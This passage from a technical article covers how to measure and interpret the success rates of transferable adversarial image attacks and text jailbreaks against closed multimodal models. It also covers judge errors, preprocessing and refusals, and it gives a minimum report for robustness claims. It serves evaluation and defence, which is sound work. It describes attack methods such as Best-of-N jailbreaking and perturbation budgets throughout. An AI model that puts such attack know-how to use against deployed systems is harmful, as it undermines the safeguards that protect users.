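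Tests of still newer models show a similar pattern. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) covers three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 image pairs for each. Its attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with about 45% for the best earlier method. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate rose from 25.0% to 55.7%, but it rose by only 7.3 percentage points on Claude Opus 5 and 9.9 on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

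A newer version of a model can have a higher attack success rate than the previous one. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded on 69.2% of images with Claude 4.6 and 76.5% with Claude 4.7. This doesn't prove that Claude became less robust, because the newer version may respond more like the source models.

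*On Success and Simplicity* draws the opposite conclusion about OpenAI's smaller models. Its attacks, crafted on ALBEF, succeeded less often on GPT-5 Nano and Mini than on GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini, which the study interprets as stronger robustness. But ALBEF was the only source model, and the newer models may resemble it less. The test gave each model an altered image with an altered caption and asked whether they matched. If "no" counts as a successful attack, as it seems to, a model also gets a worse score for correctly noticing a wrong word in the caption.

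### What a low rate can mean

A low transfer rate on a closed model has at least four possible explanations: the model resists such perturbations, the sources are too different from it, the service changes the image before the model processes it, or the model refuses to answer. For a targeted attack, a rough formula shows why the rate alone can't distinguish them:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = q \cdot t \cdot a$$

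Here $q$ is the share of perturbations that survive the service's preprocessing, $t$ is the share of those that make the model interpret the image as the attacker intended, and $a$ is the share of these cases in which the model answers instead of refusing. A rate of 10% could mean that preprocessing removes 90% of perturbations and the rest all fool the model, or that all of them survive preprocessing and the model resists 90%.

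#### Resistance or a distant source

The value of $t$ depends on the source as well as the target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that GPT-4 correctly classified 1,160 of 2,629 images crafted on the study's own robust classifier. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean GPT-4 is more robust than the classifier, because the attack used the classifier's gradients and not GPT-4's.

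GPT-4o's rates under GDA are the clearest evidence that distance can explain a low rate. The rise from 16.6% to 80.0% came from changes to the attack, not to GPT-4o. But Zhang and colleagues added the extra sources and varied inputs at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

An evaluator can test for distance between the source and target models by adding sources with different designs and training and checking whether the success rate rises. These sources should include adversarially trained encoders, because attacks made on standard CLIP transferred poorly to the robust versions of LLaVA, and a company may have trained its own encoder in a similar way.

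An evaluator can also run the same images on open models as a control. O-Attack's 95.5% success rate on LLaVA-1.6 shows that the images work, so a much lower rate on another model isn't due to a broken attack. The lower rate may still be due to that model differing more from the source models than LLaVA does, because LLaVA's encoder is itself a CLIP model.

Another check is to refine the images using the target's replies, as Zhao and colleagues did. If a few hundred queries make failed images succeed, the target was vulnerable and the source was a poor substitute for it. If they don't, the target is more likely to be resistant, though a better search could still succeed.

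#### Preprocessing

Commercial services may resize or compress images before the model receives them, which can easily damage small perturbations. When Zhang and colleagues tested defences, JPEG compression cut GDA's success rate on GPT-4o from 16.6% to 8.4%, but reducing the number of colour levels did not lower it (17.0%). The effect therefore depends on the type of processing, and outsiders often don't know which type a service uses.

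Preprocessing might also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a much lower rate than GPT-5.4 at 8/255 but not at 16/255. A step that removes faint changes and leaves stronger ones would produce this pattern, as could a difference between the models' encoders.

An evaluator can send the same attacked images at several sizes and in several file formats. If the attack success rate changes a lot while descriptions of clean images stay the same, preprocessing is probably the cause. It also helps to test the API and the public chat product separately, because they may process images differently. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes examples from ordinary browser interfaces, in which GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, so they show that such attacks can work in the finished products but not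 how often.

Preprocessing protects users from the attacks it removes, but the protection may disappear once attackers account for it, as happened with the purifiers in front of an image classifier. A low attack success rate that depends on preprocessing is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a low rate from the model itself.

#### Refusals

A model that refuses often could look robust in one test and vulnerable in another, because refusals can lower or raise the attack success rate. In Nie and colleagues' targeted test, a reply such as "I can't help with this image" doesn't resemble the description of the goal image, so the attack counts as a failure. In Zhang and colleagues' untargeted captioning test, the judge would probably mark the same reply as not describing the photograph, so the attack would count as a success.

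Counting refusals as a separate outcome on both clean and attacked images would solve this. If refusals rise only under attack, the model or a filter may be detecting the perturbation, which is a form of defence. Refusals that are equally common on clean images are unrelated to robustness.

Some models say that an image looks distorted or edited but still describe the attacker's content. Seed 2.0 Lite, which had the lowest O-Attack success rate of all 24 models, called one altered picture a "distorted, glitched image" and another a surreal edited one, but it still described boats in one and sheep in the other, as the attacker intended.

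These checks can rule out other explanations for a low attack success rate, but they can't prove that a closed model is robust. The developer, or an outside evaluator with access to the weights, could assess robustness much better by attacking the whole system, including the preprocessing, using its own gradients.

### What a high rate establishes

A high transfer rate is much easier to interpret than a low one because, without background errors, it is a lower bound on the target's worst case. GPT-5.4's 77.2% under O-Attack therefore means that at least about three-quarters of those photographs have an altered version within 16/255 that makes the model describe something close to the goal image. This conclusion doesn't depend on how similar the source models are to GPT-5.4 or what preprocessing OpenAI applies.

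This conclusion applies only to the type of failure tested. An image that makes a model identify a motorboat as sheep won't necessarily make it comply with a harmful request.

The size of the perturbation also affects what counts as a failure. Nie and colleagues show that O-Attack's perturbations contain outlines related to the goal image. When they altered a picture of a toy fire engine to look like geese on water, Gemini described a composite image of a duck superimposed on a toy-like structure, which is arguably an accurate description of the altered picture. This objection applies less to the 47.7% average at 8/255, because the added outlines have to be fainter.

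An attack success rate applies only to the model version that the researchers tested. Nie and colleagues accessed the closed models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and they warn that providers can change a model or its settings without changing the interface. Repeating the test later with the same images may therefore give a different rate.

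## What must a test include before a model can be called robust?

In the strict sense, a model is robust if no permitted change to an input can make it fail. One successful attack is enough to disprove robustness, but a model that withstands one attack may still fail under another.

Testers usually make a weaker claim, for example that attacks succeed on fewer than 10% of photographs. A measured rate of 30% refutes this claim, but a rate of 3% doesn't establish it, so calling a model robust still takes much more evidence than calling it vulnerable.

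### The worst case over several sources

Suppose a tester attacks the same items from $k$ source models. The share that at least one source breaks is

$$W(T) = \frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_T}\ \max_{j=1,\dots,k} \mathbb{1}\big[c(T(x'_j),y)\big]$$

where $x'_j$ is the version of $x$ crafted on source $j$. Each item counts once, however many sources break it. This worst case can't be lower than the best source's rate or higher than the sum of all the rates. The mean over the sources can be much lower.

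In an invented example, attacks from three source models succeed on 30%, 25% and 20% of the same images. The mean success rate is 25%, but the worst case, the share of images on which at least one attack succeeds, depends on how much the successes overlap.

| Overlap between the successes (invented figures) | Images that at least one source breaks |
|---|---|
| The best source breaks every image that the others break | 30% |
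| The successes are independent | 58% |
| No two sources break the same image | 75% |

The three rates alone can't show which row applies, so the tester has to record the result for every image.

In the LLaVA matrix from Wang and colleagues, transfer attacks on the version with the FARE encoder succeeded on 0.0%, 6.4% and 11.8% of questions, depending on the source model. The mean is 6.1%, but the worst case, meaning the share of questions on which at least one attack succeeds, is between 11.8% and 18.2%. Adding the white-box attack, which succeeded on 13.8%, raises that range to between 13.8% and 32.0%.

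The worst-case figure applies to an attacker who can send several versions of an image and needs only one to work. An attacker with a single try succeeds at roughly the rate of the source model they choose.

#### Counting repeated tries

The worst-case success rate can only rise as the tester adds source models, so it is unfair to compare a model tested from three sources with one tested from ten. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in tests of text jailbreaks. One published comparison reported a success rate of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 chances per request to get a harmful reply, while the older one had a single chance. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

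They compare this to judging a new medical treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. In their own experiment, they sent a Llama 2 model 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, with the model set to choose its words highly randomly. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model with about 50 tries. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Still, much of the jailbreak's apparent strength may have come from the number of tries.

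### Separating the pair from the protocol

To separate the effect of a test condition from that of the source and target models, a tester has to change only that condition and keep the same models and images.

#### Budget and goal

Wang and colleagues tested OPS, an attack designed to transfer between image classifiers. The source was always a standard ResNet-50, and the targets were three other standard classifiers.

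| Goal and budget | White-box rate on the source | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, 16/255 | 99.8% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong label, 4/255 | 96.4% | 14.3% |
| A chosen label, 16/255 | 100.0% | 11.7% |
| A chosen label, 4/255 | 95.0% | 0.3% |

The white-box rate hardly changes, so the attack still works on its source model in all four tests. But the transfer rate ranges from 71.9% to 0.3% with the same models.

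The group's preference for the small budget makes sense for testing whether two models share a weakness. But if attackers can realistically use a budget of 16/255, a claim of robustness has to cover it too.

#### Task, prompt and ordinary mistakes

Mistakes that a model makes without an attack can distort comparisons between tasks as well as between targets. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o's error rate under GDA was 32.0% when classifying photographs and 43.0% when answering questions about text. Without an attack, the rates were 2.2% and 19.4%, so GDA raised the error rate more for classification (29.8 percentage points) than for questions about text (23.6 points).

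If $b$ is the error rate without an attack and $r$ the rate under attack, the share of correct answers that the attack spoils is about

$$\frac{r-b}{1-b}$$

assuming that wrong answers stay wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 30.5% for the photographs and 29.3% for the questions, so the gap almost disappears. The same happens with Gemini 2.0 Flash, where 31.8% and 38.0% become 25.9% and 25.1%.

Recording which answers were correct before the attack would make this assumption unnecessary. If testers keep only the items that every model got right, as Wang and colleagues do, one weak model can eliminate most of the test. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, OpenFlamingo got 90.0% of the text questions wrong without an attack, so at most a tenth of them would remain. When target models differ this much in accuracy, it is better to filter the items separately for each target and use the items that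 both models got right only when comparing two models.

The prompt can also differ between columns. For the photograph task, Zhang and colleagues gave most models an instruction that listed the ten classes. OpenFlamingo follows instructions less well, so they gave it only the words "a photo of a". This choice is sensible, but OpenFlamingo's high error rates on the task may come partly from the prompt.

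#### The judge

The four judge models that Zhang and colleagues compared all agreed on 82 of 100 captions. Switching between the two that agreed least could change the success rate by 0 to 16 percentage points, depending on how much their disagreements cancel out.

Agreement between judges doesn't prove they are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 replies to text jailbreaks. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance (the paper gives both 53% and 57%). For some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously but were wrong, so a majority vote wouldn't have helped.

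These figures probably understate how well judges do in an ordinary test. People labelled only replies that another judge had already marked as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Deciding whether a caption fits a photograph may also be easier than deciding whether a reply is harmful. But the study shows that a judge needs to be checked on the kind of output that attacks produce.

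Judge errors can also make equally robust models look different. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $d$ the share of real successes that the judge detects, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then on average

$$r = d\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The judge labels 76% of harmful replies ($d$) and 16% of safe replies ($f$) from the first model as harmful, but 90% and 30% from the second. Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook safe replies from Claude 2.1 for harmful ones but rarely did so with other models.

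Solving the equation for the true rate gives

$$\alpha = \frac{r-f}{d-f}$$

To estimate $d$ and $f$, people must check a sample of the judge's decisions for each target, including attacks the judge counted as failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the measured rate by the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. This removes false alarms but can't add successes the judge missed. In one comparison, the correction moved the Best-of-N attack from first place to last. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, so it has many chances to get a harmless reply that the judge wrongly flags.

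False alarms also build up when a test takes the worst case over sources. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of failed attacks as successes. If three sources all fail on an image, the judge still has a 14% chance of flagging at least one attempt, assuming its errors are independent. Ordinary mistakes by the target build up in the same way.

#### Test items, refusals and changing services

A test can also count acceptable behaviour as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues reused 160 requests that an earlier study had presented as harmful, yet one of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering only one of the ten requests in the political category would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The earlier study had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

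Refusals can raise or lower the rate depending on the criterion, so they need a separate count for clean and attacked inputs.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models because they can change without notice and because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended. If a suspension interrupts a test, the requests completed by then may be unrepresentative. Testers can detect some changes to a service by sending a fixed set of clean and attacked images at the start and end of the test.

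### Is the difference larger than chance?

Even under identical conditions, two models can swap places by chance. Zhang and colleagues report these captioning rates for two targets.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and Hein | 26.8% | 23.0% | 3.8 points |
| Cui and colleagues | 24.2% | 24.6% | −0.4 points |

Qwen2.5-VL looks more vulnerable than InternVL3 to the first attack and slightly less vulnerable to the second. Whether this reversal can be trusted depends on the number of images, $n$. The study reports sampling 1,000 per dataset, but all 24 success rates in its main captioning results are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with 500 images. With 1,000 images, about half of the rates should end in an odd digit, and the chance that none would is less than one in ten million. A few rates elsewhere in the study don't fit 500 images, so the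 number may have varied.

If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the first attack and 500 images, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.6 to 9.2 points, so the two models may be equally vulnerable. With 1,000 images, the same difference would be at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

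But even a clear difference for the first attack wouldn't prove that the order changes, because that depends on the gap between the two differences. The gap between 3.8 and −0.4 is 4.2 points, with a standard error of 3.9 points for 500 images and 2.7 for 1,000, so neither number of images is enough to establish a change of order.

The choice of source model can change the success rate by much more than sampling error. With 500 images, GDA's success rate on LLaVA was 18.8 points higher when the source was CLIP-L/14 than when it was CLIP-B/16, and the standard error of that difference is only about 3 points.

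#### What a paired comparison adds

The calculation above does not account for the two targets presumably receiving the same attacked images. If some images fool almost any model and others fool almost none, the two models' results will be positively correlated, and the estimated difference between them will be more precise than the formula implies.

A paired comparison uses only the images on which the models differ. Let $n_Q$ be the number that fool only Qwen2.5-VL and $n_I$ the number that fool only InternVL3. The standard error is then about

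$$\frac{\sqrt{n_Q+n_I}}{n}$$

The first attack fooled Qwen2.5-VL on 134 of 500 images and InternVL3 on 115. If the results were independent, about 31 images would fool both models. If at least 78 did, the 3.8-point difference would be statistically significant. The published rates don't show how many images fooled both models, but a file with the result for each image would, without any new attacks.

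A confidence interval of this kind accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of images, not for judge errors or untested source models.

### What existing guidelines cover

Three of these studies also give advice on testing.

| Guideline | Purpose | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | To find out whether defended models share weaknesses | Use a small budget or a targeted attack; compare standard and robust models with the same architecture; use items that every model got right |
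| Chouldechova and colleagues | To compare success rates in text jailbreak tests | Define the failure; count tries in the same way; check that the requests are really harmful; report judge errors by target and by attack |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | To make automatic judges more reliable | Collect several flagged replies per request; correct for false alarms; choose requests that judges handle consistently |

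The advice from Chouldechova and colleagues is the easiest to apply to images because it starts with the claim the test is meant to support. They ask testers to define the failure, the range of inputs and the attacker's resources, then check that the measured rate matches these definitions.

A test of robustness needs to include the strongest attacks available, since a real attacker can use them. The rules from Wang and colleagues serve a different purpose. They allow one source model per attack and exclude ensembles, so that a high success rate is more likely to come from a shared weakness than from a clever method. A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks makes results comparable, but it needs new attacks as they appear. When Nie and colleagues changed the attack and kept the same three sources, the average success rates they measured on ten commercial models more than doubled.

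*A Coin Flip for Safety* raised its judges' average accuracy to 70% by keeping only the 41 most consistent kinds of request. Some of the gain may be due to chance, because the study used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. The selection also favors requests that are easy to judge and leaves out subtler harms, so a model that does well on it may still fail on those harms.

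### A minimum report

A report that supports a claim of robustness should include at least the following:

1. The type of failure, the perturbation budget, the number of tries and the attacker's access to the model.
2. A strong white-box attack on the whole system, including any defence, with checks for gradient masking. If nobody outside the company can run one, the report should say so.
3. Evidence that the attack had enough steps. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, several older attacks gained almost nothing after 40 steps, while GDA kept improving up to 100.
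4. Transfer attacks from varied sources: the target's closest public relatives, unrelated models, adversarially trained models and at least one ensemble.
5. The full source-target matrix, with the worst case over sources for each target.
6. Separate results for changes to the image, to the text and to both.
7. Errors and refusals without an attack, and the judge's error rates for each target.
8. Confidence intervals, the number of items and a file with the result for every item.
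9. The model version, the prompt, the settings and the dates of the test.

The report should then limit its conclusion to those conditions.

#### The cost, and a cheaper design

Crafting the attack images takes less time than one might expect, because every target can receive the same set. At GDA's speed of about 10 seconds per image, 500 images from each of six encoders would take less than nine hours. Attacks through a diffusion purifier took 2.3 minutes per image in tests by Wang and colleagues, or about 19 hours for 500. Strong white-box attacks on large models and human checks of the judge may require more resources.

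A tester can save money by working in two stages. The first is a pilot that runs many sources on about 100 items to get a rough matrix of attack success rates. The tester then keeps the strongest source for each target and adds others according to how many new items they break. Suppose the strongest source breaks 30 items. A source that breaks 20 items, 15 of them new, is then a better addition than one that breaks 25, 5 of them new.

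Wang and colleagues suggest choosing sources before the pilot by favoring models with relatively few sensitive pixels, since other defended models are more likely to be sensitive to the same pixels. This can guide the choice among robust sources, but the pilot should also include standard models, because CLIP-L/14, a standard encoder, was the best single source tested against LLaVA.

The second stage uses new items, because the sources that did best in the pilot may have done so partly by chance. The tester runs the strongest source first and tries the next one only on items where every earlier attack failed. In the invented example, if the successes are independent, this takes about 223 attacks per 100 images instead of 300. The saving is smaller for a robust target because each attack fails on more items. The second stage measures only the worst case, so the matrix has to come from the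 pilot.

Someone who only wants to show that a model is vulnerable can skip most of these requirements, because one source model and a few confirmed failures are enough.

#### Rewriting an overbroad claim

Suppose a developer tests LLaVA with the FARE encoder on images crafted on standard CLIP, sees no successful attacks and writes: "The model is robust to adversarial images." The results from Wang and colleagues support a narrower statement:

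> We tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with the FARE encoder on 500 VQAv2 questions it had answered correctly. We changed only the image, by at most 4/255, using 100 steps of PGD. Images crafted on standard CLIP changed none of the answers (95% upper limit: 0.6%). Images crafted on Sim-CLIP changed 11.8% (95% interval: 9% to 15%), and a white-box attack changed 13.8% (11% to 17%). A stronger attack may change more. We did not test larger budgets, altered questions or image jailbreaks.
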